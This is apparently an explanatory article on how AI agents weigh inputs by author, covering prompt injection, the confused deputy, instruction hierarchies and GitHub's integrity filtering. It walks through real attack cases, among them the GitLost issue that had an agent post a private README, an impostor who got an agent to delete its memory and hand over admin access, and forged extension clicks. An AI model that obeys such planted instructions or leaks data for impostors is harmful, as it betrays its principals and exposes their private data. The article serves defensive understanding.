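# Trusting AI Agent Inputs by Who Wrote Them, and the Insider Risks

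## Agents, their inputs, and trust based on who wrote them

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a mailbox, a file store or a payment system, to read data and take actions for someone. Much of the text an agent reads comes from people other than the one it works for, some of whom want to misuse it. Many systems therefore decide how far the agent should trust a text based on who wrote it. They rank an administrator above an ordinary user, an employee above an outsider, and a maintainer of a software project above a stranger who comments on it. An author label is the mark that records this rank.

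Suppose a clerk in a company's accounts office asks an agent to pay the morning's supplier invoices. The agent reads four things to do this. The first is an email in which a supplier gives a new bank account and asks for all payments to go there from now on. The second is the office payment procedure, written by a colleague, which requires a phone call to the supplier before anyone changes bank details. The third is an administrator's setting that caps any single payment at $10,000. The fourth is the agent's own notes from the week before, which include a line stating that this supplier's new account is already confirmed.

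Sorting by author quickly settles how the agent should treat most of these inputs. The setting binds the agent, the procedure guides it, and the email is only evidence of what the supplier wants. The notes are harder to judge because the agent wrote them but may have copied that line from an earlier email by the same supplier. *The Troy Moment* (2026), a study of how agents respond to claimed authority, points to the risk that an agent may store a false permission in its memory and later act on it as if it were legitimate.

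### One stream of text

A language model receives these four items in one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines an agent's context as the sequence of input tokens that goes to the model for one round of processing. Every round begins with the system prompt, a fixed block of instructions about the model's role and operating rules. The context also includes descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. To use a tool, the model produces a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model works on the longer text. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop and contrasts it with ordinary programs, which have separate interfaces for different inputs. An agent keeps all its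 inputs in the same context, with separators between the parts.

Those separators are role tags, markers that show whether a stretch of text comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that a template specific to each model flattens the whole conversation into a single token sequence, and that the model's architecture provides no separation between the parts beyond these markers. The same attention mechanism processes an instruction in an email and an instruction from the user. Role tags are also coarser than author labels. In the accounts office, the supplier's email, the colleague's procedure and quite possibly the agent's notes all arrive as tool output, so all three may carry the same tag.

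This arrangement makes indirect prompt injection possible. Without talking to the agent, an attacker places instructions in content it will fetch, and the agent follows them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a candidate who hides text in his CV telling a recruitment system's model to approve him for interview. His *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database engine treats commands and data differently, and a well-built query ensures that user input is treated only as data. A language model makes no such distinction, since it only predicts the next token from the text so far. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*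 (2026) similarly concludes that role tags and written warnings are useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

How often the attack works depends a lot on the model. Hofer and colleagues tested 80 pairs of tasks, one honest and one malicious, in simulated settings such as banking and office work. One of their methods used a second language model to write an injection and revise it based on the agent's response. It succeeded in 45.2% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and in about 5% against GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. One successful injection sat in a calendar entry and posed as a high-priority order from an administrator. The model obeyed it even though the attacker had no administrator's account.

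### The confused deputy

The supplier in the accounts office cannot pay himself from the company's bank account, but the agent can. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with less authority tricks it into using its authority on their behalf. The name goes back to the engineer Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

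Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave that name to the compiler as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to the file and let it overwrite the billing records.

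The operating system identified the compiler correctly, with no forgery involved, and the compiler did have the right to write to the billing records. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its licence and the user who invoked it, with no way to specify which it was using for each file. The engineers first added a system call that let a program choose between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise the holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing records would have no capability for them to give.

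*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that indirect prompt injection closely resembles the confused deputy problem. David C goes further and calls language models "inherently confusable", arguing that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the risk and limit the damage with a language model. Part of the reason may be that an agent takes in prose, which mixes together the request, its object and the supposed permission. Hardy's compiler took a file name in a slot meant for a file name, so there was a definite thing to attach authority to.

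David C also describes a simple rule from a discussion between Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from a party, the model's privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent reading the supplier's email would then lose access to the payment tool, which would stop the attack in the example. But the rule depends on knowing who the party is, and it gives little protection against a party with high privileges and bad intentions.

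### Principals and insiders

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1991) uses the computer security term "principal" for any source of a request, including people, machines, roles, groups and communication channels. For an agent, it is more useful to limit the term to a person, organisation or program on whose authority the agent may act. The clerk and the administrator are principals of the accounts agent, while the supplier is only an author. The colleague who wrote the procedure is a borderline case, because nobody has put her in charge of the agent but the office expects it to follow her document.

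An author label usually helps determine an integrity level, which ranks how trustworthy data is. In lecture slides on security, Lampson separates integrity from secrecy, and the two vary independently. For example, a company's published price list is reliable even though it isn't secret, and a confidential message can come from a swindler. Some deployed systems, including GitHub's, use integrity levels and call them that.

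Ranking inputs by author puts insiders near the top, so it matters who counts as an insider. *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. This includes contractors, vendors, repair staff and people who have left. A malicious insider deliberately abuses legitimate access, for gain or out of a grievance. A compromised insider is an honest person whose account, device or credentials an attacker controls.

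Older literature calls the attacker behind a stolen account a masquerader, but disagrees on whether masqueraders count as insiders. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018) reports a scheme that divides malicious insiders into traitors and masqueraders, while *Database Intrusion Detection Systems (DIDs)* (2020) adopts a definition of insider that excludes masqueraders. The latter also observes that a masquerader may be an employee using a colleague's credentials to get a different level of privilege. All of these cases look the same to the agent, because the text arrives under a real employee's name. The defences differ, though, because a stronger login check may catch a thief with a stolen password but not an employee who lies under her own login.

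### Four questions in one label

Giving each input a single rank based on its author tends to merge four questions: who wrote it, whether that is proved, whether the author may direct the agent in this matter, and whether the content is true and safe to act on. The second question concerns authentication and the third authorisation. Lazowska (2007) describes these as "who are you?" and "what are you allowed to do?" in the course slides *Authentication / Authorization / Security*.

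An answer to the first question can be useless for answering the second. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, imagines someone emailing his assistant to say that Simon wants his password reset messages forwarded to a certain address. The email attributes the order to Simon, but anyone could have written it. Lampson and colleagues account for this problem in their formal theory by treating "A quoting B" as a separate kind of principal from B, because A may be mistaken or lying about what B said.

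Proving who wrote a message does not give the author authority. If the supplier's email has a valid cryptographic signature, that proves he sent it, but he still has no right to change the company's payment records. Likewise, the company's canteen manager, writing about bank details under her own name, lacks standing, which is an identified author's entitlement to make claims about a particular subject.

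An author with both identity and authority can still be wrong. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a $100 expense claim that the records show nobody approved. The payment tool requires signatures from two of three designated officers, so it will accept the false claim if two officers are compromised, but not if only one is. The paper defines the authority cut as the size of the smallest group whose joint signature authorises an action. The cut is one where a single signature suffices and two under the two-of-three rule. With a higher cut, an attacker has to compromise more people, provided that they hold their credentials independently, but nothing more is done to check whether the claim is true. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) relies on the same distinction, standard in cryptography, between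 a signature that nobody can forge and a signed statement that is true.

This separation is older than language models. Burrows, Abadi and Needham, in *A Logic of Authentication*, set out in 1990 the steps by which a computer P may come to believe a statement X from another party Q:

- If P sees X encrypted under a key that it believes it shares only with Q, then P may believe that Q once said X.
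- If P also believes that X is fresh, meaning that nobody sent it before the current exchange, then P may believe that Q believes X now.
- If P also believes that Q has jurisdiction over X, then P may believe X.

A scheme that moves straight from authorship to trust skips the second and third steps. Even the full chain establishes X only by assuming that Q is honest and right within its jurisdiction. A malicious insider is an untrustworthy principal, a case that Burrows and colleagues say they do not attempt to deal with.

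Experiments suggest that language models also conflate these questions. Zhu and colleagues gave models approval claims in pairs of situations that looked identical, with the claim true in one and false in the other. When the claim came with authenticated, delegated authority, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the protected action on false claims 33.3 to 41.7 percentage points more often than when it came unsigned, and the rise for true claims was similar. The signature therefore made Claude rely on the claims more without helping it tell true ones from false ones. The study was small, with 24 tasks, and combined proof of identity with a grant of authority. When the researchers later varied identity cues without granting authority, the results were mixed. Claude's rate of choosing the protected action on false claims stayed at 0%, Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 98.3%, and Nemotron 3 Super's fell from 50%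 to 0%.

A model that can check a claim may not do so. Kawada and Kellis (2026) found in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* that, on a set of logic problems, models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to judge it still adopted it 93 to 100% of the time when solving the problem.

### The life of a label

The four questions come up at different moments. *AI Identity* (2026) makes this point about the identity of agents themselves, where authentication, authorisation, credentials and provenance (the record of where something came from) each cover one moment in a lifecycle. A label on a piece of text goes through similar stages, which the supplier's email can illustrate.

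First the mail system assigns a label, perhaps "external", using a rule about addresses. The rule can mislabel a message, for instance when a contractor has a company address. Next, something must authenticate the sender, or the label depends on a name that anybody could type. Even a correct label changes nothing if the software drops it while assembling the context, or if the model gives it no weight.

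The clerk may then paste the supplier's paragraph into an internal ticket, which now bears the clerk's name. Trust laundering occurs when low-trust content gains a higher trust label by passing through a trusted person, system or agent. It differs from endorsement, in which someone with the authority to raise an item's trust level examines that specific item and deliberately raises it. Intermediaries can also alter what they pass on. Zhu and colleagues compared different routes for a message among agents and found no large effect in 27 comparisons when the final wording stayed fixed. When the relaying agents could rewrite the message, ten of 27 comparisons showed large effects, although none of these recurred in three models.

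The agent may then store the text, or a summary of it, in its notes, and the supplier's name can be lost. When the agent uses what it stored, days or months later, a label that was right when the system assigned it may be stale because an employee has left or a supplier has lost control of his mailbox. Lampson and colleagues had the same problem with stored facts about which key belonged to whom, so they gave each fact a limited lifetime, after which the system had to fetch it again from the source. A short lifetime requires constant refreshing, but a long one leaves a revoked key, or a dismissed employee's label, in force until it expires. Zero trust, a security approach, likewise relies on current evidence, which it checks for each request before granting access.

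## How deployed systems rank content by its author

Some developers train the model to rank its input by role, giving the system prompt priority over a user's message and a user's message priority over a web page. Others put ordinary software in front of the model to check who wrote each item and withhold anything from authors below a chosen trust level.

### Ranking roles in the model's input

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI described the role-based approach in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They observed that models often gave the system prompt no more weight than text from users or third parties. Their hierarchy ranked system messages first, then user messages, the model's earlier output, and tool results.

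To teach GPT-3.5 Turbo this order, they generated training examples with both compatible and conflicting instructions. For a compatible example, they split a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish into separate instructions, placed these at different levels and trained the model to follow them all. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher one, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower one. They treated any instruction inside a tool result as a conflict. The training improved the model's resistance to system prompt extraction by 63% on their measure, but the model also refused some harmless requests.

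OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, made a similar order into policy. By the end of 2025 it ranked OpenAI's own rules first, followed by system messages, developers (who build products on the model) and users. Tool results, attached files and quoted text had no authority by default, so the model was to treat any instruction in them as information. A user could give them authority, for instance by asking the model to follow the steps in a document. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, as *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. The spec's foundation is now faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and it treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value.

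Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (who build products on Claude) and users. Under it, Claude should treat an operator roughly like a fairly trusted employer, and a user like a fairly trusted adult member of the public. The order isn't strict, because users keep some protections that no operator can remove. Documents, search results and tool results are not principals. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, but not simply obey them.

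Under the constitution, if a user's message includes unverified text supposedly from the operator, Claude should also be wary of trusting that text more than it would trust the user. It can be less wary when the text is a request for more caution, since Claude would follow such a request from a user anyway. This asymmetry is sensible because a forged request to be careful usually does little harm.

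Both companies rank content by its position in the conversation rather than by who wrote it. In the accounts office, the administrator outranks the clerk only because the administrator's setting arrives in the system prompt. The supplier's email and the colleague's payment procedure both arrive as tool results, so neither has authority by default. The clerk can tell the agent to follow the procedure, but someone has to think to do this for each document that matters. The ranking also works only if the model detects the role tags and gives them weight, which models do unreliably.

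### GitHub's levels

A filter in front of the model avoids that last problem, because the model never sees what the filter removes. GitHub, a site where people develop software together, has built such a filter into Agentic Workflows. This product lets a project's maintainers describe a chore in plain English, such as sorting bug reports, and have an agent do it whenever a certain event occurs. GitHub opened the product to every repository (a project's code and the discussion around it) on October 28, 2026, according to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026).

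Anyone with an account can usually open an issue (a report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in a public repository. According to GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, most agents give equal weight to every comment, issue and description. GitHub therefore places a gateway between the agent and the site. When the agent requests the open issues, the gateway works out an integrity level for each one, removes and logs those below the workflow's minimum, and passes the rest to the agent.

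GitHub's documentation, as of May 2026, defines five levels, from highest to lowest:

- Merged covers pull requests that the project has accepted, and all changes on its main branch, whoever wrote them.
- Approved covers content from the repository's owners, members and invited collaborators, and from listed trusted users and certain automated accounts. It also covers everything in a private repository, and pull requests in a public one that don't come from a fork (a separate copy of the project).
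- Unapproved covers people who have contributed to the project before, or are contributing for the first time.
- None covers everyone else, including newcomers to GitHub and people with no connection to the repository.
- Blocked covers people on a block list, whose content never gets through.

Maintainers can choose any of the first four as the minimum. With a minimum of approved, the agent sees approved and merged items. By default, a public repository has a minimum of approved and a private one has no filter. GitHub recommends merged or approved for workflows that change code, and unapproved for sorting community contributions. It suggests a minimum of none for spam detection, as long as nobody applies the agent's output without review.

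Maintainers can also make exceptions for particular people and items. Some of these use GitHub labels, which are short tags such as "bug" that people attach to an issue or pull request. The gateway first works out a base level from the author's relationship to the project, whether the project has merged the item, and whether the repository is private. It then goes down this list and applies the first rule that fits:

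1. If the author is on the block list, the item is blocked.
2. If the item has a refusal label, its level becomes none.
3. If the author is on the list of trusted users, the item rises to approved, unless it is already higher.
4. If the item has an approval label, it likewise rises to at least approved.
5. Otherwise the base level stands.

Suppose the maintainers put an outside contractor on the trusted list. Her issues normally start at "approved", but an issue drops to "none" if somebody gives it the refusal label "needs-security-review". If the maintainers later block her, an approval label can't restore her issues.

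GitHub Next's post describes the exceptions a little differently. It doesn't mention refusal labels, and maintainers can instead lower an item's level with an emoji reaction. A maintainer's thumbs-up raises a comment to approved, and a thumbs-down lowers it, by default to none. If a comment has both, the thumbs-down takes precedence. The documentation also covers reactions, but as an optional feature that maintainers have to switch on, and they aren't in the list of rules above. The procedure in the post applies every step in turn, from the author's relationship to the project to the block list, whereas the documented one stops at the first match. The two should give the same result where they cover the same settings, because trusted-user status and approval labels raise an item only as far as approved, and a block overrides everything.

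### Five items under the rules

The table shows how GitHub's rules treat five items. It assumes that the maintainers have defined an approval label and have neither blocked nor specially trusted any of the authors.

| Item | Level | Minimum settings that let it through |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's issue in a public repository | None | None |
| The same issue with a maintainer's approval label | Approved | None, unapproved, approved |
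| A stranger's pull request after the project merges it | Merged | All four |
| A comment from a hijacked maintainer's account | Approved | None, unapproved, approved |
| An unmerged item in a private repository | Approved | None, unapproved, approved |

An agent that sorts bug reports needs to read issues like the stranger's, but the default setting filters them out. Lowering the minimum to `unapproved` admits past contributors but still excludes people with no previous connection to the project. Only a minimum of `none` lets the agent read their reports, and it also lets in everything else that isn't blocked.

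Maintainers can get around this with an approval label. The label endorses a single item, so the gateway treats that item like text from a colleague even if a stranger wrote it, but the author's other writing gains no trust. For reactions, GitHub checks that the person reacting has a high enough level. The documented rule for approval labels checks only that the label is present, so it relies on GitHub's ordinary permissions to limit who can attach one.

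Merging a stranger's pull request raises it further, above even a comment by the project's founder. GitHub Next explains that an item's integrity depends on both its author and any vetting it has been through, and merging is usually the most careful vetting a project does. The reliability of the top level therefore depends on how carefully the project reviews changes. If a maintainer skims a long pull request and merges it, its text gets the same level as code that three people have checked.

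The hijacked maintainer's comment passes the filter because the attacker writes from an approved account, a limit that GitHub Next acknowledges. Once somebody notices, the maintainers can add the account to the block list, and the documentation uses the name "compromised-account" in its example of such a list. But some workflows run set-up steps before the agent starts, and the filter on those steps applies the minimum level and the repository limits but not the block list. A set-up script could still fetch the hijacked account's comments because their base level is approved.

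In a private repository the author hardly matters. Every item starts at approved or higher, whether an engineer, a contractor or a program that copies in customer complaints wrote it, presumably because the organisation has already decided whom to let in. This treats access to the repository as proof of trust, so the filter does little to help a private team unless the team uses block lists and refusal labels or sets the minimum to merged.

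### The read and write rules

The five levels are built on decentralised information flow control, a more general security model in which every agent and every piece of data has two labels, each a set of tags. The secrecy label records where data came from, such as a particular private repository. The integrity label records the data's integrity level, and for an agent it sets the lowest level the agent may read.

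Write S for a secrecy label and I for an integrity label, with a subscript a for the agent and r for the resource it wants to use. GitHub Next gives two rules:

- The agent may read the resource if S_r ⊆ S_a and I_r ⊇ I_a.
- The agent may write to the resource if S_r ⊇ S_a and I_r ⊆ I_a.

The symbol ⊆ means that every tag in the set on the left is also in the set on the right, and ⊇ means the reverse. An agent may read data only if the data is no more secret than the agent is cleared for and at least as trustworthy as the agent requires. It may write only to a destination that is at least as secret as anything the agent may know and no more trustworthy than the agent.

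This reproduces the levels if each level includes the tags of the levels below it. An approved item then has the integrity label {unapproved, approved}, and a merged item has {unapproved, approved, merged}. A stranger's issue has the empty set. An agent with a minimum of approved has {unapproved, approved}, so it may read the approved and merged items but not the stranger's issue. The write rule lets this agent post a comment at the approved level. It can't change anything at the merged level because it lacks the merged tag, so a person would have to review and merge the change.

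The secrecy half works in the opposite direction. Before an agent can read a private repository called web-app, its secrecy label must include a tag for web-app. A comment on a public issue is open to everyone and has no secrecy tags, so the write rule forbids the agent from posting one. This applies even if the comment is harmless and the agent never opened the private repository, because the rule depends on what the agent is cleared to know. The rule is strict, but it doesn't require anyone to judge whether a particular sentence contains a secret.

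GitHub splits the work between two kinds of component. A guard labels the data from one source. GitHub's own guard, for instance, labels a collaborator's review comment as approved. A reference monitor then compares the sets of tags without interpreting them. To add another source, such as the project-tracking tool Jira, developers write a new guard and leave the monitor as it is. The monitor can be small and easy to check, but its decisions are only as good as the labels it gets. If the guard marks everything in a private repository as approved, the monitor will treat it all as approved.

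GitHub currently enforces only part of this model. GitHub Next says the system tracks where secret data goes but does not yet block it.

### Lockdown mode and outside email

GitHub's earlier filter had two levels instead of five. Many agents read GitHub through its MCP server, which offers GitHub's functions as tools using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. In lockdown mode, the server passes on content from a public repository only if the author has push access, the right to change the repository's code directly.

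According to GitHub's launch announcement, the server returns an error if an agent requests a single issue or pull request whose author lacks push access. If the agent requests the comments or reviews on an item, the server leaves out those from people without push access and returns the rest. Private repositories are unaffected.

In lockdown mode, maintainers cannot make a stranger's content trusted by merging it or adding an approval label. A stranger's merged pull request ranks highest under integrity filtering, but an agent in lockdown mode gets an error when it requests the same pull request, because the stranger still has no push access. This makes lockdown mode easier to understand but less useful. As of March 2026, GitHub's workflow documentation lists jobs for which maintainers can reasonably switch it off, including sorting issues, detecting spam, producing public reports, and answering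 typed commands when the workflow separately checks the sender's permissions.

Lockdown mode is meant to stop an attack that was already known. Willison described a case from May 2025 in which an issue in a public repository contained a request for a list of all the other repositories the user was working on. The user told Claude only to "take a look at the issues". Claude had access to the user's private repositories through GitHub's MCP server, and it opened a public pull request that revealed their names. With lockdown mode on, the server would have withheld the issue if its author had no push access and the server's information about that access was up to date.

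Company email has a similar boundary. Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service, can mark messages from outside the organisation as external, and administrators can exempt particular addresses and domains. The mark is for people reading mail in Outlook, but an assistant can use the same distinction to decide what to retrieve. In June 2025 the security company Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, an attack in which an email from outside could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data. Security advice at the time included keeping external email out of the material Copilot draws on. In the accounts office, that setting would hide the supplier's request to change his bank details from the assistant, along with every genuine invoice that arrives by email, so the clerk would have to pay those invoices herself.

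### The case for filtering by author

GitHub's designers chose to check who wrote the content because they doubted that checking the content itself would be enough. GitHub Next calls content filtering a "cat-and-mouse game". Attackers can reword an instruction, split it between the title and body of an issue, or surround it with harmless text, and defenders have to adjust the filter each time. A filter strict enough to catch most attacks also removes so much legitimate content that people stop using it.

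An attacker can't get past an author rule by rewording an issue, because a stranger's issue stays at level none until a maintainer endorses it. The attacker would instead have to take over an approved account, become a contributor the project trusts, or persuade a maintainer to approve or merge something. All of these take more effort than opening an issue, and most leave a record under someone's name. The rule also takes little compute, since the monitor only compares sets of tags and doesn't need a second model to read the text. Maintainers can work out in advance what the agent will see, and can check the log afterward to find out what the gateway removed and who wrote it.

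Microsoft (2026) observed injection attempts by outsiders in public repositories that used AI agents from several vendors. In one attempt, the attacker put instructions in an HTML comment in an issue, which is hidden from a person viewing the page but visible to a model that reads the underlying text. GitHub's MCP server also filters content, removing invisible characters and hidden text of this kind before it passes an issue on. Filtering complements ranking by author because it removes tricks that no honest author needs, while ranking doesn't depend on recognising a trick.

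GitHub Next gives no figures for how many attacks integrity filtering stops or how much useful content it removes. The case for filtering is still strong for jobs that don't need strangers' text. For example, a project loses almost nothing if the agent that tidies up its code can't read comments from passers-by. The case is much weaker for an agent that answers the public, because the filter removes the messages it is supposed to answer. A person can approve each message first, but that takes up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

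GitHub has other protections besides the filter. Its *Under the hood* describes a design based on the assumption that an agent will try to do things it shouldn't. The agent runs in an isolated container, behind a firewall and without direct access to passwords or keys. While it runs, it can propose changes but can't change anything on GitHub. After it finishes, separate software checks that each proposed change is of a permitted type, enforces limits such as three pull requests per run, and removes unwanted content. Maintainers can weaken this arrangement because, as InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out, the protections don't cover workflows with direct write permission or custom jobs that maintainers add.

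GitHub also applies an author rule earlier, when a workflow starts. Its workflow execution protections let administrators list which people, roles and programs may start a workflow. By default, anyone who can write to a repository can start one. The list restricts who can trigger the agent, but not whose text the agent then reads. If a trusted program starts the workflow in response to a stranger's issue, the workflow would probably pass the check.

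### GitLost

In July 2026 the security company Noma published an attack on Agentic Workflows that at first seems to defeat all these defences. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started whenever somebody assigned an issue to a person. The agent read the issue's title and body and replied in a public comment. It could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

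Levi's team wrote an issue, reproduced in MCP Directory's *GitLost*, as a friendly note from a vice-president of sales. In it, they asked for a change to the colour of the login page, then for the contents of the README file (a project's introductory page) in the public repository. In the last item, which began with "Additionally", they asked for the same file from a private repository called testlocal. The agent fetched both files and posted them publicly. Levi reports that GitHub's guardrails were meant to prevent this and that adding "Additionally" bypassed them.

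Levi's account doesn't mention integrity filtering, so it doesn't show whether the author rule failed. MCP Directory lists the filter among the active defences, but the workflow settings it reproduces give the gateway's minimum level only as a variable, which the system fills in when the workflow runs. According to GitHub's documentation, the minimum for a public repository is "approved" unless its maintainers choose another level. That value is plausible for this run but unconfirmed.

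Who posted the issue also matters. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Noma used its own repositories for the demonstration. If the researchers posted the issue from the account that owned the repository, it would have counted as "approved" and the filter would have let it through as designed. If they used an unconnected account, either the minimum was "none" or the text reached the agent by a route that the gateway didn't filter. The published reports don't establish which account they used. GitLost is therefore good evidence that an agent with broad access can leak private files by following instructions in an issue, but it is poor evidence about whether a stranger's issue can get past a minimum of "approved".

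Several developers objected that Noma had created the problem itself. MCP Directory reports that the workflow's declared permissions covered only its own repository, and that the researchers had separately supplied an access token that also covered the private one. GitHub tells users in its documentation to limit access to the repositories a workflow needs. The objection is fair about who was to blame, but some companies probably do use a single token for the whole organisation because it is convenient. According to MCP Directory, Noma told GitHub about the attack before publishing it, and they discussed changing the documentation as the remedy. GitHub had not changed the code when the article appeared.

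A correctly set author filter would still have left two ways for this attack to work. First, a project that wants its agent to answer questions from the public has to admit strangers' issues, and this workflow's purpose was to reply to issues. Second, the request could come from an insider, such as an employee who is a member of the public project but has no access to testlocal. Her issue would enter at the approved level, and the agent could fetch the file for her, which would make it a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. The filter would not block the README itself either, because a file on the main branch of a private repository has the highest integrity level.

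The secrecy half of the write rule would stop the leak in both cases. An agent cleared to read testlocal could not post a public comment, no matter who wrote the issue. GitHub tracks this half but does not yet enforce it, so GitHub Next lists leaks between repositories among the problems that integrity filtering can't prevent. Until it does, maintainers can get much the same protection by giving the agent a token that covers only the repository it works in.

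## Whether the system and the model know who is speaking

GitHub can identify which account posted an issue, and its gateway applies the trust level before any text reaches the model. Many agents lack one or both of these advantages. Some systems identify the speaker by a display name or a click that somebody else can fake. Others label the text correctly but rely on the model to act on the label, and the model may respond to how the text sounds instead.

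### When the system gets the author wrong

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty AI researchers tried to break a group of agents that had email accounts, stored files and access to the chat service Discord. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, and each had an owner who had set it up. A researcher named Chris owned one agent, Ash. Someone else repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users, and Ash refused and referred the person to Chris. The person then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused again because it detected that the account's user ID, which stays the same when the display name changes, didn't match Chris's.

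The trick worked when the impostor opened a new private channel. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation, and it judged who was speaking mainly by display name and tone. The impostor got Ash to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, then changed Ash's name and reassigned administrative access.

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's standing instructions so it can compare IDs in every channel. They point out that this only works on Discord, and that an agent that also takes requests by email or through other services may have no stable ID to rely on. The model would still be making the comparison, which a few lines of ordinary code could do more reliably. This was a single case involving one agent, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

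Systems can also mistake a program's action for the user's. Claude for Chrome is a browser extension from Anthropic that lets Claude work in websites where the user is logged in. In July 2026, Manifold Security reported that other extensions could start tasks in it by faking a click. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the current version and confirmed the flaw. The extension loads one of nine fixed tasks after a click on a particular button on claude.ai. Three of these tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but the extension did not check that record before loading a task.

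The attack works only if the user has already installed a malicious extension that can run scripts on claude.ai, and the attacker can only choose from the nine tasks. By default the user also has to approve the task before Claude reads anything, but a setting called "Act without asking" removes that step. Anthropic had introduced the fixed list of tasks in May after an earlier flaw, ClaudeBleed, in which Claude's extension trusted the claude.ai site without checking which script was sending the request. Manifold reported the forged click on May 21, and Anthropic replied that it was already tracking the underlying problem, but there was still no fix on July 14.

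The forged click worked with all three Claude models that users could select (Opus, Sonnet and Fable). The extension accepted the click as the user's before any model was involved, so a model better at spotting impostors would not have helped.

### Envelopes and signatures

Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes a defence against impersonation for nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company. It uses a trusted metadata envelope, a block of information about each message that the framework writes and the sender cannot edit:

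1. A message arrives, and the framework writes an envelope with the sender's identity, the channel, the time and routing details.
2. The framework marks as untrusted whatever the sender or another outsider could have written, including display names, quoted and forwarded messages, chat history and tool output.
3. Standing instructions tell the model to believe only the envelope about where a message came from and what authority it has.

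If the framework took the sender's identity from the Discord user ID, the envelope would have identified Ash's impostor in the private channel too. But the last step depends on the model obeying, so Maiti calls this the most brittle of the deployment's four layers of defence. He reports that labelling untrusted content made the agents less likely to follow injected instructions, but gives no figures.

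The envelope is also only as reliable as the framework's information about the sender. Maiti describes it as cryptographically structured but doesn't specify a signature scheme. A digital signature would mean that the framework no longer had to take the messaging service's word for who sent a message. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Each employee has a private key, which only she holds, and a public key, which the company records under her name.
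2. When she sends a message, her software combines it with the time and the intended recipient, computes a short fingerprint of the result and signs the fingerprint with her private key.
3. A gateway in front of the agent checks the signature against her public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the message.
4. The gateway rejects messages that are too old or that it has already seen, so an attacker can't capture a genuine request and send it again.
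5. The gateway looks up what she is allowed to ask for and writes her verified identity into the envelope.

A signature shows whose key signed the whole message, but not who composed each part of it. If the clerk in the accounts office pastes the supplier's paragraph about his new bank account into a message to the agent, the gateway will correctly identify her as the sender, and the signature will cover the supplier's words along with her own. An email forwarded as an unaltered attachment can keep the supplier's own signature, if it had one, but pasted text can't. Maiti's untrusted label covers quoted and forwarded text, which helps if the mail program marks the quotation. If the clerk pastes the paragraph as plain text, the framework can't detect that she didn't write it.

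Identifying the sender doesn't ensure that the agent takes the sender's identity into account. Maiti notes that in the *Agents of Chaos* study, agents ran file commands for any non-owner who asked.

### Role probes

Even a correct label from the software helps only if it influences the model. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) studies this influence through hidden states, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent each token as it processes text.

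In ordinary conversations the role tag and the style of the text go together. A user's message has a user tag and also sounds like a question or a request, so a classifier trained on such messages could learn to recognise either one. Ye and colleagues separated the two as follows:

1. They took passages of ordinary web text, 1,250 for each model.
2. They wrapped each passage in the tags for five roles in turn: system, user, the model's own reasoning, its answer, and tool output.
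3. They ran every version through the model and recorded the hidden states.
4. They trained a linear classifier, which scores each role with a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, to identify the tag. Because the wording was the same under all five tags, the classifier could learn only what the tags changed.

They call this classifier a role probe. For a token t with hidden state h_t, it gives a probability for each role. The probability of the user role is the token's "Userness":

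Userness(t) = P(user | h_t)

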